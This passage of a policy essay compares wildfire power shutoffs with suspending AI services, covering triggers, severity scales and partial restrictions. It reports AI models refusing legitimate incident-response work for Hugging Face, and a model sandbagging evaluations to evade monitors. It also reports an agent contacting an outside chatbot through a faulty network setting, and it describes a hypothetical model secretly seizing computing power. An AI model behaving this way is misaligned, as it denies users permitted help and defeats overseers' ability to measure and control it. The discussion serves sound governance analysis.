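It also leads to a bad outcome if every provider uses it. Suppose two equally capable models each serve half of the 20 million users and have the same flaw. Suspending either one would cost up to $300 million and prevent almost no harm, because attackers would move to the other. Suspending both would cost $600 million and avoid $1.2 billion of expected harm. Yet each company could correctly say that acting alone was pointless, and both models would stay on.

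Substitutes also reduce *C*, because ordinary users can switch too. A suspension may then be nearly useless against attackers but also cause fairly little loss. Suspension is worst when attackers can switch easily and ordinary users can't, as when a hospital has approved only one model but attackers will use any model available.

Unlike a windstorm, which ends by itself, a flaw in a model remains until somebody fixes it. If the provider restores the service after ten days without fixing the flaw, it has delayed the harm but may have prevented very little of it.

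### Adding up different people's losses

The $600 million in the example is the sum of 20 million losses of $30 each. If officials value a life at $10 million, an invented round number, that sum equals the value of 60 lives. Under the rule, they would then keep the service on even if suspending it was expected to save 50 lives and cost each user only $30.

Some people object that no number of small losses can outweigh a death. The objection is serious, but taken literally it would rule out many ordinary activities that societies allow, such as driving, which gives many people a modest benefit and kills some of them.

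The average can also hide large losses from suspending the service. A few of the 20 million users might depend on it for medical care, and $30 would be a very poor measure of their loss. One partial solution is to first keep the service on for those users or give them a substitute, then add up only the remaining losses. Rhodes and colleagues' model can similarly be set to give hospitals extra weight, although they weighted every customer equally in their test.

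Compensation would also help. People have less reason to object to a loss that benefits others if the people who benefit pay for it, but customers who lost power in California and Colorado have received very little compensation.

### False alarms and trust

A provider that correctly suspends its service for a 1% risk will usually seem to have made a mistake. Across 100 such suspensions, each with $200 billion at stake, users would lose $60 billion in total to avoid an expected $120 billion of harm. The policy would be worthwhile even though about 99 of the suspensions would be false alarms.

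The calculation leaves out the effects of earlier suspensions. After several false alarms, users may ignore warnings or move to a service with weaker safeguards. The next suspension would then reach fewer of the people who might cause harm, which would lower *e*. Repeated suspensions could also reduce *C*, because people who expect interruptions have a reason to arrange a fallback.

Trust may depend on how alarms are explained as well as how many there are. DeAngelis wrote that the utilities' poor reporting in 2019 had left the public "uninformed and angry". That is one judge's impression, and it doesn't show how many false alarms people will tolerate.

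### The precautionary reply

One response to this uncertainty is to stop trying to calculate *p*. On this view, if a harm would be catastrophic and permanent, a provider shouldn't wait for a reliable estimate before acting. Users can recover from ten days without a service, while some disasters are irreversible, and measuring both in money hides that difference. A suspension might therefore be justified even when its expected costs are somewhat higher than its expected benefits.

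A suspension can also cause permanent harm, and the probability of that harm may be just as uncertain. Someone on home oxygen can die in a power shutoff. A company that loses an AI model it uses to find security flaws may suffer a break-in it would otherwise have prevented. A rule against taking any unknown risk of disaster would forbid both suspending the service and leaving it on. In 2009 the California commission took the opposite precaution from the utility and presumed that the power should stay on.

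Unless it requires some minimum probability of disaster, the precautionary argument would also justify keeping any powerful model off indefinitely, since people can always imagine a catastrophic use for it. A more limited version would require a specific explanation of how the flaw could lead to disaster, and would end the suspension on a fixed date unless new evidence supported extending it. It would apply only where users could recover from what they lost, so anyone whose life depended on the service would need a working substitute before the shutdown.

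## Choosing the warning sign that triggers a suspension

Weighing the harm a suspension would cause against the harm it would prevent takes time, and a utility facing a windstorm or a provider with a new jailbreak report may have only hours. Both need a *trigger*, a measured value or finding at which they consider or begin a suspension. If they choose it in advance, they don't have to argue about it during the emergency.

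### From weather to a trigger

Utilities look mainly at wind, humidity and the dryness of vegetation. Wind breaks lines and spreads fires. Dry air draws moisture out of grass and twigs, so a spark that would die in damp grass can start a fire. A gale after a week of rain may bring down as many wires as one in dry weather but start no fires. San Diego Gas & Electric's 2008 plan therefore combined all three measures.

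The utility also has to decide how high to set each level. Suppose that it looks back over 200 windy days on one line, in an invented example, and finds that the line would have started a fire on eight of them. It can then see how different wind thresholds would have performed:

| Power goes off when gusts reach | Days without power | Fires prevented | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
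| 60 mph | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 mph | 25 | 6 | 19 | 2 |
| 40 mph | 90 | 8 | 82 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 mph prevents two more fires and adds 17 false alarms. Lowering it again to 40 mph prevents another two fires but adds 63 more false alarms. Preventing the last few fires adds the most false alarms because those fires start on days that look almost the same as harmless ones.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the utility has to measure something besides gusts. Suppose the grass was too damp to burn on 50 of the 90 days with gusts of at least 40 mph, and none of those 50 was a dangerous day. If the utility cut power only when the grass was also dry, it would have 32 false alarms instead of 82 and still prevent all eight fires.

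### Scoring a whole power line

A long power line may cross both dangerous and safe country, but the utility usually can't switch off only the dangerous part. It has to combine the readings along the route into one score. Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data*, compared six ways of doing so. They illustrate the problem with three lines drawn across a map, where each square of land has its own fire-risk score:

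| Line | Highest score on the route | Average score | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Medium | 100 | 67 | 330 |
| Long | 100 | 60 | 420 |

The three lines are equally dangerous when ranked by highest score, but the medium line is the most dangerous by average score and the long line is the most dangerous by total score. Each method has some merit. The total, for example, reflects the fact that a longer line has more places to fail, but it can also make a long line through mostly safe country look dangerous.

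Piansky and colleagues then tried the methods on a model of California's transmission grid with about 11,000 lines. The lines follow real routes, but the model's electrical details are invented. For fire risk, the team used the US government's daily maps for 2020.

The first rule switched off a power line on any day when its score was above a fixed threshold, the 95th percentile of scores for all lines on all days. This rule switched off 10 to 100 times as many lines as utilities had in the past. Over the year, it switched off 6,376 different lines using the highest score, 5,204 using the average and 1,206 using the total.

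The 95th percentile only ranks days and lines against one another. Even in a mild year, about one score in 20 will exceed it, or roughly 550 lines on an average day for a grid this size. A threshold needs some link to the number of fires it would prevent, which a percentile alone doesn't provide.

For comparison, they had a computer choose which lines to switch off each day so that customers lost as little electricity as possible, with no more total risk than the fixed threshold left. Customers lost about 80% less electricity than under the fixed threshold. The computer switched off slightly more lines but chose ones that mattered less to customers, as Rhodes and colleagues' model did on a much smaller grid.

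The study treats every line as equally likely to fail, so an old line and a new one through the same grass get the same score. The computer's plan may also keep the power on in a dangerous area so that it stays on somewhere else, which people in the dangerous area might not accept. Even so, a saving as large as 80% suggests that crossing a threshold should prompt a utility to work out which lines to shut off, rather than determine the shutoff by itself.

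### The Eaton fire

Edison's largest shutoff, in January 2025, left some important lines on. On 7 January, residents in the foothills north of Los Angeles phoned Edison and begged it to cut the power around Altadena. Minutes after 6 p.m., witnesses saw a fire under an Edison transmission tower in Eaton Canyon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison knew before Eaton fire that cutting power risked igniting blaze*. The fire destroyed more than 9,000 structures and killed at least 17 people.

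Edison had already shut off some of the distribution lines near the canyon, the smaller lines that usually run on wooden poles to homes and businesses. It did not shut off the transmission lines, which carry far more power across the canyon on metal towers, until well after the fire started. The transmission lines had a higher wind threshold, which Edison said the wind had not reached.

When the newspaper published its report in February 2025, investigators had not yet established the cause. Edison acknowledged that its equipment may have played a role, and the current in its lines over the canyon had risen briefly at about the time the fire began. Lawyers for the victims suggested that a tower idle for years had somehow become live again. If Edison's equipment did start the fire, the fire was the terrible result of a missed hazard.

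A higher threshold for shutting off transmission lines is defensible. Metal towers are generally stronger than wooden poles, and shutting off a transmission line can black out places far from any fire danger. In March 2022 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, estimated that shutting off a handful of key lines, including some through Eaton Canyon, would have a "Direct Load Impact" of 900 to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a million households use on average. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the remaining lines could also overload, heat up and sag until they arced, so the shutoff might have started a fire somewhere else.

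But Edison did not use this defence. Its spokeswoman said the 2022 study did not affect the company's decisions that day, and the grid operator said it had never meant the study to guide shutoffs. The risk of overloading was also partly fixable. The operator had approved a $17.3 million upgrade about three years earlier, and Cody Warner, an energy scholar at Berkeley, said it could have allowed Edison to shut off the canyon lines safely. Edison had postponed the work, citing late materials and difficulty scheduling outages.

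Edison later tightened its criteria for cutting power to transmission lines. That is understandable, but one fire is weak evidence for any particular threshold. Edison would also need to know how often similar winds had damaged its transmission lines and how often they had done no harm. Stricter criteria will probably cause more false alarms, and a false alarm on a transmission line can leave far more people without power than one on a distribution line.

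### Rating a jailbreak

AI providers have no equivalent of a wind gauge. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it complained that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Companies didn't know which findings to deal with first, and governments had no standard for when to act. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

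| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

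The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. Anthropic published an early draft of the full scale after Fable 5 came back.

Capability gain may be the hardest to score because it depends on what other tools are available. SecurityBrief UK describes the draft's example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a major advantage, but a model that finds it today gives them none because ordinary scanning tools can find it too.

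That makes sense for a single flaw, but it can understate the danger as models improve. If five companies' models can all help with the same dangerous task, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low, even though attackers are much better off than before the five models existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this problem in one of its tests for biological weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. That baseline will become less realistic each year, but it prevents dangers from being discounted just because they have become common.

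Combining the four scores is difficult in the same way as scoring a power line. A jailbreak that would greatly help an expert attacker but is narrow, difficult to use and known to only one group would score high on one criterion and low on three. An average would rank it below a mediocre jailbreak that everyone knows, even though the group that has it might be a hostile intelligence service.

The scale probably wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable 5. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wrote two weeks after the suspension that the exact severity of the jailbreak "remains contested". Anthropic would have given the jailbreak a low score for capability gain, since weaker models could produce the same results, and officials might have scored it higher. But with a shared scale, they would have had to say which criterion they disagreed about.

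The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of use, and is modeled on CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

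A severity rating becomes a trigger only when somebody attaches a response to it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not specify a suspension. Its example of such a jailbreak was one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a shutdown would then be an emergency response.

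### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's main trigger depends on what a model can do, whether or not anybody has found a jailbreak. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards.

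This commitment is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted in July. Experts suggested at the time that the models that broke into Hugging Face might already have crossed the threshold. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

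By 1 September OpenAI was sure that the model warranted a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model to the public two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. A Critical rating therefore still allows a release once the company has met certain conditions, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

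OpenAI was right to act in August before it had proof, since a false alarm would not have interrupted service for any customers. "Cannot rule out" would be an unworkable trigger for suspending a service already in use, because a provider can almost never rule out a serious flaw.

### What happens after release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models already in use as well as new ones. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to show how the company complies with Californian and European law. Under this framework, a single incident is severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

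OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. After release, response teams investigate and contain incidents, but no stated level of danger requires them to suspend the service. The closest thing to such a trigger is the record OpenAI makes when it accepts a model's risks, which lists the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them "may no longer hold". That record would be a natural place to name the findings that would justify a suspension. For models under the European rules, however, OpenAI promises to respond with a new risk assessment and an updated report when those reasons fail.

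OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a much firmer procedure for the company's own research, in which a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down. This is a sensible precaution in research, but in a public service a fault in the safety system would cause an outage for everyone.

Deciding to suspend an AI system can take much longer than carrying out the suspension. On 20 September 2026, during a training task, an AI agent used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

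A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a 30-minute limit for ruling out serious alerts. If that limit applied here, staff took about five times as long as they should have. A faster switch would have made little difference.

One OpenAI trigger operates in the live service. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI can use a sensitive trigger here because each false alarm interrupts only one task.

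| Trigger | Where it applies | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical rating | Training and release | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| Risk above OpenAI's acceptable level | Release | Do not deploy without further safeguards |
| Serious alert not ruled out in 30 minutes | Training and internal testing | Pause the activity |
| Decision to use Control Room | Research | Stop the model's output within 35 seconds |
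| Alert from Astra's live monitor | Deployed service | Pause or stop one task |
| Anthropic's most severe class of jailbreak | Deployed service | Begin preliminary mitigations |

The strictest triggers apply to halts that few people outside the company would notice. None sets a level of danger at which a provider must switch off a whole service that people are using, so a provider in Anthropic's position in June 2026 would still have to set that level under pressure.

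### When a good test is usually wrong

Suppose a provider does adopt such a trigger and tests every jailbreak report it receives. One report in 200 describes a truly severe flaw. The test detects 95% of the severe flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It sounds reliable, so a positive result might seem to call for an immediate suspension. Out of 20,000 reports, the results would be:

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
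|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| Test negative | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 positive results are correct, so a positive result means about a 9% chance of a severe flaw. Most positive results are wrong because there are 199 minor reports for every severe one, and the test misclassifies a small share of them. A provider that received 1,000 reports a year and suspended its service after every positive result would go offline about once a week to catch about five severe flaws.

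The 9% figure is still useful because it is about 17 times the chance before the test. If the possible harm is large enough, a 9% chance may even justify a suspension under the cost-benefit rule. In most cases, it would be better to run a second test before suspending. If that test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, two positive results would mean a 64% chance of a severe flaw. However, requiring two positive results would miss about ten of the 100 severe flaws, compared with five when only one is required.

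Making the two tests independent is difficult. If both use the same model to judge the same transcript, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add very little.

The answer also depends on who sends the reports. Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and because it is public, it is likely to attract many minor findings. If one in ten reports from an experienced research team were severe, the same positive test would mean a 68% chance of a severe flaw. Officials who heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon therefore had some reason to take it more seriously than an anonymous tip. Nobody has published how often such reports are severe, so the rates of one in 200 and one in ten are both invented.

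### Why weather is easier to forecast

A utility can estimate its own error rates because it has long records, like the ones behind PG&E's models. The lines and trees change over the years, but wind and dry grass behave much as before. AI models change within months. OpenAI wants to build structured, evidence-based arguments for the safety of its training, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

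Weather is also easier to measure. A wind gauge gives a number that other people can check, while a test of an AI model may show only what testers managed to get it to do. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company had to build a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws.

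A model can also hide its abilities, a problem utilities don't face when they measure wind. OpenAI reported that when its testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. The company had no sign that Astra was generally less obedient than its predecessor. Attackers who know which requests set off an alert can also break an attack into smaller steps that don't.

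Utilities don't measure everything well either. Piansky and colleagues point out that the chance of a fault at any given time and place is small and hard to assess. A utility may also not know how close its wires are to the nearest branches, because inspections are expensive.

Forecasters also know by the next morning whether the wind arrived, so they can correct their forecasts every day, even if nobody learns which fires a shutoff prevented. A provider that suspends a model may never learn whether anyone was about to exploit the flaw. If it leaves the model on, an attacker may use the flaw for months before anyone traces a break-in to the model.

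Providers could collect some of this evidence themselves. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm, and lets any employee propose an incident for publication. To set a trigger for suspension, a provider would also need to keep the reports it dismissed, with the severity it first gave each one and what investigators later found. Without those reports, it could count its false alarms but couldn't tell how many hazards it had missed.

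## Restricting part of a service instead of all of it

Once a trigger is met, a utility or provider still has to decide how much of the service to switch off. One widely shared principle is that anyone who suspends a whole service should be able to explain why a narrower restriction would not be enough. California's rule that power shutoffs be a last resort reflects much the same idea.

It is hard to decide when a narrower measure "would do," because it nearly always leaves some risk that a full suspension would remove. Almost no narrower measure would qualify if it had to be just as effective, but if it only had to reduce the risk a little, nobody could ever justify a full suspension. Power lines are a good test of the principle because researchers have estimated how much risk one narrower measure leaves.

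### Cutting a line only when something touches it

Utilities normally set circuit breakers to tolerate brief surges of current, so that customers don't lose power whenever a twig brushes a line. In dangerous weather, they can switch to *fast-trip settings*, which make the breakers far more sensitive, so that they cut power within a tenth of a second of a fault, such as a branch falling on a wire. Customers keep their power unless a fault occurs, whereas a preventive shutoff cuts it off whether or not one occurs.

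San Diego Gas & Electric has used these settings since about 2010, and Edison began in 2018, according to CPUC's *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*. PG&E tried them on 11,500 miles of line in 2021 and in 2022 extended them to all its local lines in high fire-threat areas.

Warner and colleagues used PG&E's records from 2015 to 2023 to estimate how many fires the settings prevented. They studied 767 circuits, the local lines that each serve a few hundred to a few thousand customers, with about 25,000 miles of line in areas with high wildfire risk. They counted only fires that began when vegetation touched a line, because those fires accounted for 98% of the 1.3 million acres burned in fires linked to PG&E's local grid.

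A utility tends to protect its most dangerous lines first, so simply comparing protected lines with unprotected ones would be misleading. Warner and colleagues therefore trained a computer model on weather, terrain and past fires to estimate how likely each circuit was to start a fire on a given day without the new protections. To study extra tree clearing, they matched 84 heavily cleared circuits with 95 others that had nearly the same risk. From 2022, PG&E used fast-trip settings on every circuit in the study, which left no circuits without them to compare. For these settings, the researchers instead compared dangerous days after the change with equally dangerous days in earlier years, when PG&E would have turned the settings on if they had been available.

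On high-risk days, fast-trip settings made a circuit 82% less likely to start a fire (95% confidence interval 67% to 90%). Extra tree clearing reduced fires by 48%, though the true figure could be as low as 3%.

The fast-trip result comes from comparing different years, so other changes at PG&E could explain part of it. Warner and colleagues adjusted for the obvious changes, including tree clearing, buried lines and shutoffs. When they included low-risk days, the estimated reduction was only 58%. That figure is probably too low, because it compares high-risk days when the settings were on with many low-risk days when they were off.

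Another reason to doubt that the 82% applies in a windstorm is that the high-risk days in the study were hot and dry but not especially windy. Their average wind speed was about 7 miles per hour, slightly below the average for all days. Utilities mostly use shutoffs in high winds, when more wires break, and even a sensitive breaker may miss a broken wire.

The 82% also measures the number of fires, not the damage they cause. The 2018 Camp Fire destroyed two-thirds of the buildings lost to fires from PG&E's equipment during the study period. One fire of that size among the remaining 18% could do more damage than all the prevented fires would have done.

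Even so, fast-trip settings are good value. PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of line, and Warner and colleagues estimated that fires would still destroy about 4,500 buildings over 40 years after that work. Combining fast-trip settings with shutoffs would reduce the risk to the same level with little or no burying. This would save the $30 billion mentioned earlier, even after counting the cost of the extra outages.

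Those outages came to six or seven million customer-hours a year in 2022 and 2023. At the average loss of $330 per customer per day calculated earlier, they cost customers roughly $80 million to $100 million a year. Customers can't prepare for them, because nobody knows when a branch will fall.

The commission's rules on shutoffs didn't cover these outages. In July 2022 a group of rural counties and local power agencies asked for rules on fast-trip settings, and the three large utilities opposed the request. Four years later, CPUC's *SED Monthly Performance Report* (2026) still described formal guidance as limited. In August 2026 the commission required the utilities to report fast-trip outages separately, but it declined to make them identify fixes for lines with chronic outages, according to RCRC's *CPUC Adopts New Reliability Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026).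 RCRC represents the rural counties and had lobbied for the change. A narrower measure can therefore be better for customers overall and still give them less protection when it goes wrong.

### When a full shutoff is still worth it

Suppose a one-day shutoff for 1,000 customers would cost them about $330,000 in total. With no other protection, the shutoff would be worthwhile if the expected fire damage that day were more than $330,000. If fast-trip settings had already removed 82% of the risk, the shutoff could prevent only the other 18%, so the expected damage without any protection would have to exceed about $1.8 million.

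When a utility uses a narrower measure, such as fast-trip settings, the remaining risk on most dry days will be too small to justify cutting everyone off, but in the worst storms it may be large enough. Warner and colleagues likewise suggest using fast-trip settings routinely and adding shutoffs when the danger is extreme. A full suspension of an AI service should therefore have to prevent enough additional harm, compared with restricting part of the service, to justify the additional loss.

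### Dividing a line into sections

A utility can also make the shutoff smaller. Suppose a line from a substation serves 800 customers in a town and then 200 more in the hills. Without a switch between the two groups, the utility has to cut off all 1,000 customers to protect the hills. If it installs a switch, called a sectionalizing device, at the edge of town, it can cut off only the 200. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) installed these devices in fire-prone communities after hearing complaints at public meetings about shutoffs.

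The switch is much less useful if the line crosses the hills before it reaches the town, because the town then needs electricity from another line or from local generators. CPUC staff list both methods among PG&E's measures in their *2020 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post Event Report Review*. Rhodes and colleagues caution that a small separate grid may not be realistic if its generators can't run stably by themselves.

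In its June 2025 shutoff, PG&E cut power to 16,223 customers and said that its mitigation efforts had spared about 61,500 more. By that count, about four in five customers who would have lost power kept it. PG&E has a reason to report a large number, and the figure depends on which lines it assumes it would otherwise have cut. But it is plausible that these efforts spared customers, because each additional switch gives the operator another point at which to limit the outage.

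These measures all depend on equipment that the utility has to install before the storm. AI providers need similar preparation.

### Five ways to restrict an AI model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed five kinds of action a provider could take when it discovers a danger in a model already in use. These actions work only if the provider controls access to the model, so they don't apply to open-weight models.

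| What the provider limits | Recent example | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Mythos 5 returned in June 2026 only for named American organisations | Checks on who the users are |
| Frequency of use | No clear recent case with a safety purpose | A count for each user, and a way to spot duplicate accounts |
| Features or abilities | Fable 5 blocks some cybersecurity requests | Working safety classifiers |
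| Purposes | Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Contract terms, and some knowledge of what customers are doing |
| Everything (shutdown) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Control of every copy, and a fallback for dependent users |

A provider can limit users by blocking people it distrusts or by cutting off everyone except those on an approved list. The approved list is useful when the provider doesn't know who the attackers are, and it can keep a hospital or power company connected during an otherwise complete shutdown. A provider can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but it may know nothing about people who reach its model through another company's product. It needs that company to check those users and share the results.

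Providers can already limit how often customers use a service. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI sorts API customers into six usage tiers, from a free tier to one for customers who have paid $1,000. These tiers are mainly commercial, but a provider could lower the limits in an emergency. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a provider raises its hourly limit, and someone then uses AI agents to destabilise a small country's government. The provider restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

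Slowing a model down helps if the harm depends on volume, as it does with disinformation or automated break-ins, but does little if a single answer is enough to enable harm, as with instructions for making a pathogen.

Limits on features come closest to fast-trip settings, because a classifier can block one request while the service continues. A classifier's mistakes are also less disruptive, since each usually blocks one request, while a sensitive breaker that trips by mistake cuts power to everyone beyond it. But a classifier has to judge what a text is for, which is harder than measuring current. Providers also need records to find and fix gaps in what their classifiers catch. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days for this purpose, and acknowledges that the policy has real drawbacks in its dealings with customers.

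Limits on purposes depend heavily on users being honest about what they intend, since a bank and a thief could make the same request for computer code. The refusal to the military was a standing policy, not a response to a newly discovered danger, so it shows that a provider can attach such limits to a contract, but not how quickly it could impose one in an emergency.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering answers and a high one for a shutdown. If filtering disrupts users a hundredth as much as a shutdown and prevents half as much harm, it is worth doing at one-fiftieth of the probability of harm that would justify a shutdown. A provider can therefore start filtering while it is still working out how serious the danger is.

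### How an order against foreign users cut off everyone

The June 2026 order limited who could use the service, but it led to a shutdown because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. Blocking access from other countries would have left foreigners in the United States with access and cut off Americans abroad, whom the order did not mention.

Checking passports when people opened accounts would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through a company's internal tools or automated agents. A request from an American bank's account might come from a Canadian employee or from software that a Canadian started the night before. The law firm advised businesses to find out which of their users and systems could reach the models, directly or indirectly. That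 could take a large company weeks, but the order took effect immediately.

A few days' delay might have allowed some business customers to show that they could keep foreign staff out. An approved list was more practical for Mythos 5, which only a small group of known organisations could use. The government accepted one two weeks later, so the main obstacle in June was probably not technical.

Nationality was also a poor indicator of danger. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence service could use an American's account. Limiting features would have addressed the jailbreak more directly, but this would have been difficult too. According to Anthropic, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Many programmers ask for that every day, so any quick filter would have blocked a lot of ordinary work.

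One possible stopgap was to send every programming request to the older Opus 4.8 and leave Fable 5 available for everything else. Anthropic could not do this on its own, because the order concerned who used the model, not what they used it for. And if Lutnick wanted both models offline, as a US official told Axios, better identity checks would not have kept the service running either.

### Leaks and evasion

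The main objection to partial restrictions is that they leave some of the danger in place. Fast-trip settings on power lines leave 18% of the risk on average. Unlike falling branches, attackers look for ways around a restriction. They can open new accounts, hide their location or steal an approved customer's password.

Anthropic reported that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and a provider that noticed 99 blocked requests could close the account. Anthropic also said that the few answers that got through lacked the detail an attacker would need. The greater danger is a different technique that is new to the classifier.

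Sometimes the leak justifies a full shutdown. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters faster than the provider can repair them. The provider considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue from there. The principle requires this kind of explanation, which identifies the narrower measure and describes how it would fail.

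### Blocking the people who need help

Partial restrictions also affect legitimate users, and the effect can be worst in an emergency. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused much of the work.

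Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The blocking caused a delay but apparently no lasting harm. A smaller company without suitable machines or staff might have fared much worse. The safeguards on public models did not stop the intruders, which were OpenAI's own models in internal tests with reduced safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) rightly notes that the incident doesn't show that ordinary access to hosted models caused the break-in. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards.

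A provider could reduce this problem by approving security teams in advance and applying looser filters to them, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But each approved account becomes more valuable to a thief, and a small company may not think of applying until someone has broken into its systems.

Wrongful blocking can also be harder to see than a shutdown, which users notice and complain about. When a filter becomes stricter, each user sees only a few refusals and may not know that anything has changed. Anthropic disclosed that its new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but not how many more. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether, for programmers, the restriction is much narrower than a shutdown.

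### Waiting too long

A partial restriction can also give decision-makers an excuse to delay a necessary shutdown, because taking some action can make a danger seem under control. Edison's partial shutoff before the Eaton fire doesn't prove this, since the transmission lines had their own wind threshold.

Delay is most dangerous when nobody understands the cause of a problem. O'Brien and colleagues describe a model that starts giving strange answers overnight. An automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who keep getting them. By 5 a.m. the staff have concluded that somebody has hacked the system. They later discover that the model itself was responsible and had been secretly using other customers' requests to gain computing power.

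The partial restriction was useful in this scenario because it reduced the number of people exposed while staff investigated. It was safe only because someone was checking whether the problem continued and had the authority to restrict the service further. The company's senior managers were asleep, but its emergency plan allowed the night team to shut the model down without waking them.

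## What warning users are owed

A night team that can shut down a model without first contacting its managers can also do so without warning users. How much warning users should get depends on what they could do with it and whether it would add to the danger. California's rules on power shutoffs cover the first question in great detail but hardly address the second, because announcing a shutoff doesn't make the wind any stronger.

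### California's timetable

In CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022), the commission's staff brought together the rules on notice:

| When | Whom the utility must tell |
|---|---|
| 48 to 72 hours before the shutoff | Emergency services, water and phone companies, state agencies and neighbouring local governments |
| 24 to 48 hours before | Everyone else who may lose power |
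| 1 to 4 hours before, if possible | Everyone affected |
| When the power goes off | Everyone affected |
| Just before it returns | Everyone affected |
| When it is fully back | Everyone affected |
| Within two hours of deciding to cancel | Everyone affected |

The organisations in the top row are warned first because other people depend on them. A water company, for example, may need a day or two to get generators to its pumps.

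The commission accepts that a utility can't always give advance warning, so it asks for these times "whenever possible". A utility that misses them has to explain why in its report afterwards.

Each warning must state who sent it, what the danger is, whether it affects the reader's location, what to do, and how long the shutoff will last. The utility can give the times as a range, and it should say when it will next contact customers. It has to use several channels, such as calls, texts, emails and social media, because "people rarely act on a single warning message alone", according to the state's guidance. It must send the warnings in English, Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and in Korean and Russian where many customers speak them.

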